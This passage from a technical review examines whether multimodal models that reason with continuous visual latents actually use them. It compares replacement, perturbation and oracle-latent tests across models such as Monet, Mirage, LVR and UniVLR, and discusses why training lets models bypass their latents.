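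A stronger version of this test covers parts of the image and measures how much each latent changes. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran it on their own method, AMVL, in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning*. AMVL also has no visual targets. In training, it makes one set of latents from the image, the question and the correct answer, and another from the image and the question alone. The model learns to answer from the first set, but only the second is available when the model is used, so KL terms pull the two sets together. The first set could encode the answer instead of evidence from the image, and one of the KL terms is meant to limit this.

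When they covered patches of a photo, the latents shifted most when the patches were around the object in the question, such as a motorcycle or a comb. This is good evidence that the latents depend on the relevant region, but it does not show that the answer depends on the latents. The answer could still come from the photo's own tokens, as in the harbour example.

The other AMVL probes have the same limit, and further weaknesses. Permuting the image changed the latents more than permuting the text did, but an image usually fills many more positions than a question. The researchers also found that neighbouring latents resembled each other more than distant ones, and concluded that the latents hadn't collapsed. But they compared only the eight latents within a sequence, and latents can also collapse by becoming nearly the same for every image. Eight distinct vectors that never changed from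 image to image could produce the same pattern.

AMVL's other results give some reason to doubt that its answers depend much on the latents. In a version without the KL terms, the latents available at inference were unrelated in direction to those the model had learned to answer from, with an average cosine of −0.02. This version still scored 81.2 percent on V*, against 81.7 for ordinary tuning and 84.3 for full AMVL. Adding random noise to the full model's latents, scaled to the uncertainty the model predicts, lowered its score to 82.2 percent, a loss of four questions. The developers interpret this small drop as robustness, but we would also expect it if the latents mattered little.

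Hidden states at ordinary words respond to the image too. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) took unified models' hidden states at the words of a question and rendered them with each model's own image generator. For a question whose answer is "Africa", the pictures showed an elephant that neither the question nor the answer mentioned. Running the same probe on ordinary words would therefore be a useful control for any probe of latents.

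### The token-overlap test

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, offer a more quantitative test. Their model, L2T, generates visual tokens from a fixed list of codes, each standing for a type of image patch. In training, software tools crop or edit a photo, an encoder converts the result into codes, and the model learns to write those codes. Any visual content is therefore learned from supplied targets rather than emergent. The test is meant to rule out the possibility that the codes work only as pause tokens.

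They took 24 examples from HR-Bench, kept the question fixed and changed the image. They then compared the new codes with those for the original:

- similarity = 1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer sequence

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one code, so two sequences of 20 codes that differ by three replacements have a similarity of 85 percent.

| Image | Similarity to the original's codes (%) |
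|---|---|
| Original, run again | 90.2 |
| Enlarged to twice the size | 84.0 |
| Stretched | 83.0 |
| Flipped left to right | 72.8 |
| Noise and a small mask added | 69.6 |
| 8K counterpart, possibly with a different crop | 67.6 |
| Unrelated image | 41.5 |

The codes depend on the image, since every version of the same scene gave a much higher similarity than an unrelated image. The 41.5 percent similarity for unrelated images is a baseline that doesn't depend on the particular scene. With only 24 examples, the order of the rows in between is uncertain.

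Chen and colleagues' test doesn't support their conclusion that the model uses visual information when it reasons, because the test compares codes without measuring any effect on the answer. Their ablation suggests that the codes contribute little. When they replaced every code in the first training stage with the same meaningless token and left the later stages unchanged, accuracy fell from 71.2 to 70.6 percent on perception benchmarks and from 56.5 to 55.4 percent on reasoning benchmarks.

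### Changes that alter the right answer

Sensitivity tests are more informative if the change to the image also changes the correct answer, as repainting the boat would. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that latents respond only weakly to such changes. The AMVL heatmaps are compatible with this result because they show which patches affect a latent most, but not whether the effect is large enough to matter.

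Another check is whether latents can be used to answer other questions about the same part of the image. If they hold a picture of the boat and not just the word "red", they should also help with its shape or position. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* tests this on Monet with 30 multiple-choice questions. With Monet's latents as the only input, accuracy was lower than guessing from the text of the questions. Thirty questions is a small test, but Monet had the advantage of training on real helper images.

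Latents with better visual content may not improve the answers. In *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026), latents became progressively better aligned with the relevant visual evidence, but accuracy fluctuated and didn't improve to match.

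## What happens to the answer when the latents are changed?

Latents can change with the image without affecting the answer, so researchers also overwrite the latents while keeping the image and the question the same.

### What each replacement can show

Five replacements are common, and they remove different things:

| Replacement | What it removes | If accuracy holds | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
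| Zeros | All content | The model didn't need the content | It needed the content, or the zeros disrupted it |
| Random noise | All content, though the noise can match the latents' usual size | Same as zeros | Same as zeros, with less risk of disruption if the size matches |
| One fixed vector for every question | Everything that differs between questions | The model didn't need latents specific to the question | It needed them, or the vector disrupted it |
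| Another example's latents | Information about this question | Same as a fixed vector | The answer probably depends on the latents' content |
| Skipping the latents | The content and the extra computing steps | The model needed neither | It needed the content, the steps or just the usual format |

Zeros are the easiest replacement to make, but their effects are the hardest to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. When Viveiros and colleagues replaced the latents of one version of Monet with zeros, its accuracy on VisCoT fell from 76 to 41 percent. With latents made from a crop of an unrelated image, it scored 75 percent. The fall to 41 is therefore weak evidence about whether Monet needs the right visual content. Perturbed latents also made another version of Monet stop before giving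 an answer in the required format, so the researchers had to prompt it to finish.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions on neural networks often push hidden states outside the range a model produces by itself. Sometimes this is harmless because later layers ignore the difference. In cases they call pernicious, the unusual state activates pathways the model doesn't normally use, and the model may give the expected answer for a reason that doesn't normally apply.

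An unnatural replacement can also hide a model's dependence on its latents, because a model that normally uses them might ignore obvious noise and rely on the photo instead. In the puzzle tests described earlier, Qwen3.6-Plus did much better with an image of pure noise than with a picture of the wrong maze. Latents from another example are plausible but misleading, like the wrong maze, so they are a more demanding test.

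*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of swap as probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is a state that the model really produces. But *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the swap deletes only the information that varies between examples. If a latent carries a signal to answer briefly on every question, the swap leaves that signal in place. If a model's latents are nearly the same for every question, the swap changes almost nothing, so accuracy will hold whether or not the model uses them.

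### Informative latents and hidden changes

A latent that the model doesn't need may still be informative. In the harbour example, both the latents and the photo's own tokens could supply the colour of the boat, so removing either might leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally uses both. *The Hydra Effect* documents related self-repair in language models, where a later layer partly compensates when researchers disable the attention in an earlier one. Replacing the latents while the model can still see the photo therefore tests whether it needs them, but not whether they contain information or ever contribute to the answer.

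Accuracy can also stay the same when many answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both with its own latents and with replacements. The replacements may have changed no answers, or they may have changed 27, with 12 going from right to wrong, 12 from wrong to right, and three from one wrong option to another. In the second case, the latents influenced many answers but didn't improve accuracy overall.

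A fall in accuracy needs the same treatment. Suppose the score on 100 questions drops from 80 to 72 because 12 answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least 12 of the 16 would go from right to wrong in about 4 percent of cases. If 20 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, the drop would still be eight points, but a split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur by chance in about 11 percent of cases. Viveiros and colleagues use a paired test of this kind. The other studies in this section mostly report accuracy alone.

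Changing the latents can lower the probability of the correct answer without changing the answer the model gives. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* replaces some latents, keeps the others fixed, and measures how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. If the correct answer is "red" and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still answers "red", but the log-probability falls by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.41.

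### Latents that are nearly alike

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (ICML 2026), Li and colleagues first tested whether the latents depend on the input, then whether the answer depends on the latents.

For Monet and LVR, they sampled 100 questions from five benchmarks, covering fine detail, general knowledge, reading text and interpreting tables. Mirage specialises in particular tasks, so they tested it on its own maze data. They then measured the cosine similarity between latents at the same position in different questions, such as the third latent of each, and between all the latents produced for a single question.

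Latents at the same position were very similar across questions, even questions from different tasks, and the similarity was greater at later positions. The latents also drifted towards a single vector within each run. LVR's had collapsed by the second step. Monet's started out distinct but lost most of their variety by the fifth. Mirage's had hardly any variety at any point. Image tokens and the hidden states at ordinary words had much lower similarity, so the similarity among latents isn't just a general property of vectors inside these models.

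Mirage's result is the least surprising, since mazes look much alike. For all three models, high similarity is weaker evidence of missing information than it seems. If the latent for a red boat is (10, 1) and the latent for a green one is (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 99 ÷ 101, or 0.98, yet the second entry distinguishes the colours perfectly. Vectors can look alike because they share a large component, even when a small one carries the content, so a replacement test is needed to find out whether the remaining differences matter.

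### Replacing the latents of Monet and Mirage

Li and colleagues forced every latent in Monet, at every position and for every question, to be the same vector. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Untuned Qwen2.5-VL | Monet with its own latents | Monet with one fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 76.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 45.8 | 46.9 | 46.2 |

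Scores rose 0.5 points on V* (one question) and fell 1.0 on HR-Bench 4K and 0.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Monet kept its whole lead over the untuned model on V*, the only one of the three benchmarks where it had been far ahead, so that lead didn't depend on the latents differing from one photo to the next.

The other two rows are less clear. The fixed vector removed about a third of Monet's lead on HR-Bench 4K and nearly two thirds of its lead on MME-RealWorld-Lite. But both leads were small, and 0.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite is about 13 of its 1,919 questions. On HR-Bench 4K, accuracy fell from 55.0 to 53.0 percent on questions that involve several objects and didn't change on questions about a single object.

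Li and colleagues replaced Mirage's latents in four ways on the VSP mazes, testing versions of the model from two stages of its training. When the replacement was noise, they gave it the same mean and spread as the real latents so that a difference in size alone wouldn't disrupt the model.

| Mirage version | Own latents | One fixed vector | Noise added | Noise instead | Values near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
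| Stage 1 | 64.2 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Stage 2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 35.5 |

Nine of the ten scores are consistent with a model that does not use its latents. The exception is the stage 2 model with latent values near zero, which lost 41.5 points and began to repeat itself. Pure noise also has no visual content, yet it lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so the visual content was not essential. The stage 2 model evidently needs values of roughly normal size in those positions, but almost any such values work.

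This is strong evidence that Monet and Mirage don't need the content of their latents on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence about how they normally behave. Neither a fixed vector nor noise is a plausible latent for the wrong picture, so either model might have relied on the photo instead. Li and colleagues compared LVR's latents but didn't replace them.

### Asking the latents other questions

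In the same work, Li and colleagues ran the 30-question probe of Monet described earlier. They saved the latents that Monet produced for photos and questions from V*, then wrote new questions about other attributes of the same objects.

Given only the latents, Monet did worse than a model guessing from the question text. Given the original photo, both Monet and the larger Qwen3-VL 32B answered 23 of the 30 questions correctly, so the questions were answerable.

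Thirty questions are too few for fine comparisons. Each question is worth 3.3 points, and a score of 23 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 59 to 88 percent. The gap between the latents and the photo was measured only on Monet, with questions the researchers wrote themselves.

The design also combines two difficulties. Monet produces latents to answer a particular question, so it may sensibly store a boat's colour and nothing about its shape. It also never learned to answer from latents without a photo, so latents alone were an unnatural input, just as a run of zeros is. Asking Monet the original questions with only the latents as input would help to separate these explanations. If that failed too, the latents would be either empty or unreadable to the model that made them, and either result would count against the claim that models imagine in latents.

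### Describing the picture in words

If the latents carry so little information, ordinary text might be able to replace them. Li and colleagues tested this with CapImagine, a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained to describe each helper image in text instead of producing latents.

CapImagine's training data began as the 125,000 chains that Monet's developers had assembled. Where the helper image was a crop, Qwen3-VL 4B wrote a short caption of what the crop shows. Where it was a marked or edited version of the photo, the model described what had changed, such as which figure in a table was now highlighted. Another pass smoothed the captions into the surrounding reasoning. At inference, CapImagine gets no helper image. It writes what a closer look would reveal and then answers.

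Li and colleagues also filtered the data, which comes mostly from VisCoT, because many of the VisCoT questions were ambiguous or had answers that contradicted the new captions. Only 17,000 examples remained.

CapImagine beat Monet on every benchmark in their main comparison. Their introduction reports a lead of 4.0 points on HR-Bench 8K and 4.9 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, but the scores in their results give leads of 2.7 and 7.9. To find the source of the lead, they trained further versions. In two of them, a single placeholder token replaces the caption or helper image, so the model learns from chains without the visual step.

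| Benchmark | Monet | Monet, filtered data | Placeholder, all data | Placeholder, filtered data | CapImagine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 83.3 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.0 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 68.0 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.9 | not reported | 46.1 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| BLINK jigsaws | 50.0 | not reported | 56.0 | 59.3 | 64.7 |

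The captions account for only part of CapImagine's lead over Monet. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, filtering the data raised the placeholder model's score from 46.1 to 53.5 percent, and adding captions raised it by only another 1.3 points. The captions added nothing on HR-Bench 4K and 0.9 points on HR-Bench 8K. Their clearest gains were 3.1 points on V*, or six questions, and 5.4 points on the jigsaws. Untuned Qwen2.5-VL scored 62.7 percent on the jigsaws, so CapImagine's lead there is large mainly because Monet had fallen to the level of guessing.

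The result for the placeholder model trained on all the data is perhaps more important. This model uses no latents, captions or reinforcement learning, yet it roughly matches Monet on the first four benchmarks. Monet's three supervised stages and special reinforcement learning method therefore added very little on those benchmarks compared with leaving a placeholder in the reasoning chain.

Li and colleagues chose the best-performing checkpoint during training, which may inflate CapImagine's score by about a point. A fairer reading of their comparison is that text does at least as well as latents on these tasks, and that cleaner data helps more than either. But the data explanation doesn't account for Monet, which did not improve when they retrained it on the filtered examples, so its training didn't capture whatever the placeholder model gained from them.

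Li and colleagues also tested whether CapImagine depends on its captions. They removed its answer, had Qwen3-32B rewrite the captions to lead to a wrong conclusion, and let CapImagine finish. Accuracy fell from 85.9 to 22.5 percent on V* and from 74.1 to 24.0 percent on HR-Bench 4K. They conclude that the captions have a much stronger causal effect than latents.

They probably do, but the two tests aren't comparable, because a rewritten caption supports a wrong answer and a fixed vector supports no answer at all. The earlier comparison of wrong text with wrong crops had the same flaw. Replacing every caption with the same bland sentence would be closer to the fixed-vector test, and the placeholder results suggest that this might do only modest damage.

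Li and colleagues acknowledge that text is coarser than a vector with thousands of entries. On Hyperphantasia, a benchmark that requires mentally continuing a trajectory or joining dots, CapImagine beat Monet on the easy and medium puzzles but scored lower on the hard ones (20.25 against 22.25 percent). They present CapImagine as a way to expose the weakness of current latents and don't reject latent reasoning in principle, hence the "not yet" in their title.

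### Contrary evidence from UniVLR

Monet and Mirage write text around their latents, so they can also reason in that text. *UniVLR* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removes the written reasoning, and its model produces 12 latents and then the answer.

Each training target starts as a canvas showing the written reasoning and the helper image together. For a jigsaw, the canvas might hold a few sentences about the edges next to a picture of the completed photo. A vision encoder processes the canvas, and its features are averaged down to 24 vectors. The model, again built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, learns to produce those vectors from the question and the original image. It scored 82.7 percent on V*, compared with 77.4 for the untuned model and 75.4 for one tuned without latents.

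Jiang and colleagues argue that UniVLR's latents matter partly on the basis of a map of hidden states, in which the latents overlap with image tokens and lie well apart from words. Like Mirage's similar map, this one doesn't show that the latents hold information about a particular image.

Jiang and colleagues also tested changes to the latents on HR-Bench. They set the latents to zero, injected random noise, or repeated the first latent in every position, and accuracy fell each time. They highlight two results on the 8K images. Setting the latents to zero lowered accuracy on questions about several objects from 58.8 to 53.2 percent, and repeating the first latent lowered accuracy on single-object questions from 78.8 to 73.0 percent. They infer that the latents carry information relevant to the task.

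Each fall is about 22 answers out of 400. HR-Bench has only 100 questions of each type, apparently in four versions each, so the evidence is weaker than 400 separate questions would give. Both falls are still nearly three times the largest fall that the fixed vector caused in Monet.

On questions about several objects, the untuned model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 51.8 percent. UniVLR scored 7.0 points higher, and replacing its latents with zeros removed 5.6 of those points, as we would expect if the latents produced the gain. On single-object questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 80.3 percent, and UniVLR was slightly worse even with its latents unchanged. Repeating the first latent lowered its score to 7.3 points below Qwen2.5-VL's. UniVLR had no gain to lose on these questions, so the unusual input more likely disrupted the model.

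Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of latents from 0 to 36 and got the weakest results with none. This test has the same weakness as other skipping tests, because UniVLR never trained to answer without latents. The model trains with 24 latents but uses only 12 to answer, which makes it hard to believe that each latent holds a definite part of the canvas. If it produces them in the order of the targets, row by row, it answers after covering only the top half of the canvas.

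### Whether the two results conflict

Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, tested UniVLR and several other latent models before building their own, CVRR, which removes the bypass. They used three replacements:

- latents produced from a blank image
- latents from an example with a different answer
- noise that matches the size of the real latents

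The original image stayed in the sequence when the latents were altered. UniVLR's accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points under any of these alterations. That is one question out of 191 on V*, which is probably the benchmark used. Several of the other models also stayed close to their normal accuracy.

By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found falls of more than five points in the same model, but the two groups changed the latents in different ways and seem to have used different benchmarks. Zeros and a latent repeated 12 times are unlike anything in UniVLR's training, whereas latents from a blank image or another example are ordinary latents with the wrong content. Monet showed the same pattern, as zeros cut its accuracy on VisCoT almost in half while an unrelated crop left it unchanged.

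Both sets of tests use noise, and its scale may affect the results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that results with noise depend heavily on how much a researcher adds. Park and colleagues matched the scale of their noise to that of the latents.

The benchmark might explain the difference instead. On V*, a model that can find the object in its image tokens has little need for help from the latents. An 8K image has about 33 million pixels, and Jiang and colleagues capped the input at roughly 4 million, which still leaves up to 5,120 image tokens to search. The latents can't restore detail that the model never received, but they might help it find the relevant tokens. If so, they would matter more on HR-Bench 8K than on V*, and both groups' findings would be correct for the benchmarks they tested.

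Evidence from a related model family supports the explanation that the latents work as a kind of format. *CALR* (2026) covers models that compress written reasoning, rendered as an image, into latents. In its tests on continuous latents, replacing them with latents from another problem or with a constant hardly affected the answers, but deleting them or replacing them with size-matched noise lowered accuracy by 42 points. Those models needed a suitable vector in the right place, but it didn't have to come from the question being answered.

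UniVLR could be similar, but its requirements would have to be looser, because it tolerated matched noise in the tests by Park and colleagues. Giving UniVLR another question's latents on HR-Bench 8K would settle the matter. If accuracy on the questions about several objects again falls by five points, the model uses the image information in its latents. If accuracy does not change, the drops that Jiang and colleagues found came from feeding the model inputs it had never learned to handle.

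## Why do models bypass their latents?

Two explanations appeared in May 2026. Viveiros and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. Most helper images only repeat part of the photo, so latents made from them add little information. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* attributes it to the training objective. The loss on the answer falls whether the model uses its latents or the photo directly, and the second is easier to learn, so the model makes little use of its latents even as they improve.

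If the training data causes models to bypass their latents, developers need helper images that show something new. But a model may learn to skip even those images if the cause is the training objective.

### Correct latents barely help

Models might bypass their latents simply because the latents are bad. To test this, Viveiros and colleagues gave four models oracle latents on questions from VisCoT, the main source of training data for LVR, LanteRn and Monet. These are the percentages of correct answers, with LanteRn and Monet tested after reinforcement learning:

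| Latents supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| Oracle latents | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |
| From a crop of an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 82 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 82 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |

Oracle latents raised LVR's accuracy by four points, but removing the latents raised it by five. For every model, at least one uninformative replacement came within a point of the oracle latents or beat them.

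The content of the latents still had a small effect in two of the models. Monet scored five points higher with latents from the right crop than with latents from a wrong one, and LVR scored four points higher. However, both models can do about as well with no latents.

On BLINK and V*, every model also stayed within two points of its normal accuracy under at least one replacement. LVR sometimes did better without its latents. Setting them to zero raised its accuracy on 265 BLINK questions from 68 to 76 percent, and skipping them raised it from 78.1 to 83.7 percent on GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photos. LVR's latents evidently do influence its answers on these questions, but they lower its accuracy.

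Viveiros and colleagues also ran significance tests on six versions of the four models, using VisCoT, BLINK and V*. To pass, a version had to do significantly better with its own latents than with each replacement. None of the 18 combinations of version and benchmark passed. This is a demanding standard, and a small contribution from the latents could easily go undetected on V*, which has only 191 questions. The VisCoT result is more convincing because that benchmark has 3,000 questions.

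### What a crop adds to a visible photo

In the harbour example, the photo's tokens already hold the boat's colour, and latents made from a crop of the boat only repeat it in a coarser form. If a model in training already gives "red" a probability of 0.95 from the photo, its loss on that word is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so learning to read the latents could reduce the loss by at most 0.05. If the model could only guess between two colours, the loss would be 0.69, and the latents could reduce it much more. Training on questions that the model can answer from the photo therefore creates almost no pressure to use the latents.

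A crop does add one piece of information, which is where to look. This could help a model that has trouble finding the boat.

To measure how much the crop helps, Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on its usual data after removing the roughly 30 percent of questions that a much larger model could answer without the picture. They trained a second version with pause tokens in place of the latents. Both versions scored 79 percent on new questions, even though LanteRn received oracle latents during the test, so the hint about where to look didn't help on these questions. It might help more in an 8K image, where finding the object is harder, but they didn't run the comparison there.

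### Training data that makes latents useful

If this explanation is right, a model should learn to use its latents once they carry something it can't get from the photo. Viveiros and colleagues first arranged this artificially by masking the relevant region of each training photo but still making the oracle latents from the intact crop. In the harbour example, the boat would be blanked out in the photo and visible only through the latents.

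The model trained this way scored 75 percent with oracle latents, 59 percent with noise or zeros, and 61 percent with latents from an unrelated crop. A pause-token version also scored 59 percent. The models scored 79 percent on intact photos, so masking lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and the oracle latents recovered 16 of them. Viveiros and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to detail lost in compressing the crop.

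This shows that LanteRn can learn to read latents, but the set-up has no practical use. Without a helper image, a model can't produce latents for a region it has never seen.

Their more realistic test uses Tetris-like shapes. Each puzzle shows a shape (A), the same shape rotated (B), and a different shape (C). The model has to apply the same rotation to C and choose the result from four options.

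Suppose the rotation is 270 degrees clockwise, the same as a quarter turn to the left. C is an upright bar of four squares, with a fifth square attached to the right of the second square from the top. A quarter turn to the left moves the top of the shape to the left and its right side to the top. The options are:

- a flat bar with the extra square on top, second from the left (the correct answer)
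- a flat bar with the extra square underneath, second from the right (C turned 90 degrees clockwise)
- an upright bar with the extra square on the left, second from the bottom (C turned 180 degrees)
- C unchanged

All four contain the same five squares, so the model can't eliminate an option by counting. It has to work out the orientation.

Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested it on 400 others:

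| Latents supplied | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 86 |
| The model's own | 33 |
| From another puzzle's helper image | 30 |
| Noise | 26 |
| Zeros | 25 |
| Pause tokens, in a version trained with them | 34 |
| Guessing | 25 |

The model did far better with the right latents than with any replacement, so here the answer clearly depends on what the latents contain. But the model had learned only to use the latents, not to produce them, and when it had to generate its own, it did no better than the version with pause tokens.

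The 86 percent needs some care because the helper image appears to show C after the rotation, which is the correct answer without its colour. The model only has to match that shape to one of the four options. Mirage's maze images also contained the answer, since the route was already drawn on them. The example puzzle in the paper states the angle of rotation in the question. If the others do too, the model didn't have to infer the rotation from A and B, and it still couldn't picture the result.

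The puzzles also reveal a problem with the proposed remedy. A latent is worth reading only if its content is hard to get from the photo, but such content is also hard for the model to produce. Written reasoning avoids this by splitting a hard problem into easy steps. These latents require the model to rotate a shape in one step, which may be too much. Viveiros and colleagues also trained this version only with oracle latents as inputs, so it was never trained to continue from latents it had produced itself. A later training stage might have raised the 33 percent.

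### Latents that come out nearly alike

To find out why the model's own latents were so poor, Viveiros and colleagues compared them with the oracle latents for 300 VisCoT questions. For each question, they ranked all 300 sets of oracle latents by cosine similarity to the model's set, then checked whether the question's own oracle set was in the top ten. They also measured how similar the sets were across questions.

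| Model | Right oracle latents in the top ten (%) | Similarity among the model's own latents | Similarity among oracle latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 6.9 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| LVR | 10.0 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| LanteRn (before reinforcement learning) | 6.3 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Monet | 7.0 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LanteRn on rotation puzzles | 2.2 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The right set would land in the top ten by chance about 3 percent of the time on VisCoT and 2.4 percent on the puzzles. The latents therefore hold a little information about the correct crop on VisCoT questions, but none that this test can detect on the puzzles. This fits the puzzle results, in which the model's own latents were no more useful than pause tokens.

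In ILVR, LVR and LanteRn, the targets differ from question to question much more than the model's predictions do. The loss may encourage this, because a model that is unsure which latent to produce does best by producing an average one. Suppose a model can't tell whether the target is (4, 3) or (3, 4). If it picks one, its squared error is 0 or 2, an average of 1. If it always produces (3.5, 3.5), the error is 0.5 every time. In Monet, however, the oracle latents are nearly alike, so the predictions could be similar to one another without being far from their targets.

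Errors that accumulate from one latent to the next are another cause, but probably a smaller one. Viveiros and colleagues gave LVR correct latents for the first few steps and let it continue on its own. With four correct latents, the similarity of the fifth to its target rose from 0.47 to 0.52. But the first latent, which comes before any errors can accumulate, had a similarity of only 0.48.

Whether the latents have collapsed depends on the measure. Li and colleagues also found, using cosine similarity, that the latents grow more alike as the sequence goes on. Lin, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *LIFE-VLR*, took the latents that LVR and Monet produced for 512 questions, subtracted the average at each step, and counted the independent directions needed to cover 95 percent of the remaining variation. In both models, the count rose sharply from the first latent to the second and stayed above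 its starting level. They conclude that the later latents don't collapse.

The two findings are compatible, because subtracting the average removes the large shared component that makes latents look alike, as in the earlier example of the red and green boats. But random variation also spreads over many directions, so a high count of directions doesn't show that the differences are informative.

The later latents seem to be less useful. When Lin and colleagues filled every latent position with a copy of the first latent, LVR and Monet both did better than with their normal sequences. With 24 positions, LVR scored 51.0 percent with copies and 47.1 percent with its normal sequence, while Monet scored 31.8 percent with copies and 29.1 percent with its normal sequence. Copies of any later latent did worse than copies of the first.

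Pushing LVR's latents apart changed accuracy erratically, while pushing them towards the image tokens of the correct region raised it by up to 1.4 points, or seven questions. Relevant content in the latents matters more than variety, but even relevant content helped LVR very little, which agrees with the small effect of oracle latents.

### An objective that allows the bypass

The usual training objective adds a text loss and an alignment loss, neither of which requires the model to use what its latents contain. The alignment loss depends only on how the model produces latents, so it can reach zero even if the model's answer probabilities are the same whatever latents it receives. Such a model can also bring the text loss as low as the photo allows. *CALR* makes this argument for models that reason over rendered text, and it also applies directly to photos. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026)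 makes the same point about ordinary next-word training.

The argument proves that training permits the bypass. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* goes further and claims that joint training causes it. In the paper's checkpoints from joint training, the latents kept improving while accuracy fluctuated, as mentioned earlier. At step 2,500, accuracy had only returned to its level at step 500.

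The team then gave the latents from each checkpoint to the original Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which had none of this training. Its accuracy rose steadily with latents from later checkpoints. The team concludes that the latents had become more useful and that joint training had "silenced" them.

The latents may instead help by hinting at the answer. The same work reports that they increasingly favoured answer-related words during training. A latent that favoured "red" would help the untrained model even if it held no picture of the boat. Giving that model latents from a different question about the same photo would help to separate these explanations, but the team reports no such control.

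Their other evidence is that, as training progressed, attention during the answer shifted from the latents towards the image tokens. But Viveiros and colleagues found that attention is a poor guide to whether a model uses its latents. In LanteRn, LVR and Monet, answer tokens attended more to vectors of zeros than to the model's own latents. In LVR, for example, the zeros received 2.8 percent of all attention and the latents 1.8 percent.

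The first latent also came to predict very strongly the marker that ends the run. This is a plausible side effect of training, because the same hidden state has to serve as a latent and score the next token. Halving the weight on the answer loss reduced the effect and raised accuracy at step 500. This is the most direct test of the objective, since only the weight changed. However, the result comes from one checkpoint, and in ILVR's training, accuracy varied with the loss weight without a clear pattern.

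### Optimising latents for each question

The team's repair freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the latents, separately for each question. It starts by placing four copies of the model's end-of-text vector after the photo and question.

In the warm-up, the method ranks the image tokens by how much attention they receive from the question. It assigns each latent two relevant tokens and four irrelevant ones, with no overlap between latents, so that the four latents don't become copies of one another. Five optimisation steps then pull each latent towards its relevant tokens and push it away from its irrelevant ones.

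The next stage tries to make the model use the latents. At each latent position, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. The method measures the entropy of the ten likeliest, which is low when one word dominates and high when the probabilities are spread out. It rewards latents whose entropy falls along the run:

- reward = average over neighbouring pairs of max(0, entropy at one latent − entropy at the next)

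If the four entropies are 2.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.0, the drops are 0.5 and 0.6, the rise counts as zero, and the reward is (0.5 + 0 + 0.6) ÷ 3, or about 0.37. The method adds a small random change to the latents, measures the reward, and moves the latents in the direction of that change, by an amount proportional to the reward. It repeats this 15 times and keeps the best version.

This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison. The gains ranged from 1.9 points, on ScienceQA and on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, to 8.7 points, or 13 of 150 questions, on BLINK's puzzles in the style of IQ tests. On MMVP, accuracy rose from 68.7 to 73.0 percent. Outside that comparison, the gain was only 0.6 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines.

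The repair needs no training but makes each answer slower. On MMVP, the average time per question rose from 2.9 to 3.7 seconds, and peak memory rose from 31 to 36 gigabytes. LVR took 0.6 seconds per question.

The model also fails in a characteristic way on some calculation problems where the exact answer isn't among the options. After the warm-up alone, it often hedged and picked the closest option, which was correct. After the reward stage, which favours confidence, it committed to a wrong option.

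Most of the gain on MMVP came from the warm-up, which raised the model's score to 72.0 percent before the reward stage added another point. On HallusionBench, the reward stage contributed slightly more than the warm-up.

The team also tested whether the answers depended on the optimised latents. Removing them lowered accuracy on MMVP by 4.3 points, but this only restates the gain from using them, because the model without them is the untuned Qwen2.5-VL. Replacing them with latents from another question is more informative. This lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, to 2.7 points below the untuned model, so the content of the latents matters. The same interventions changed LVR's accuracy by at most one point.

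That content may not be visual, though, because latents that push the model towards one answer option would also mislead it when moved to another question. The method shows that a model without latent training can benefit from vectors tuned for the question at hand. It doesn't use a jointly trained model, so it doesn't show that the latents of LVR or Monet can be unsilenced.

### Better latents for different readers

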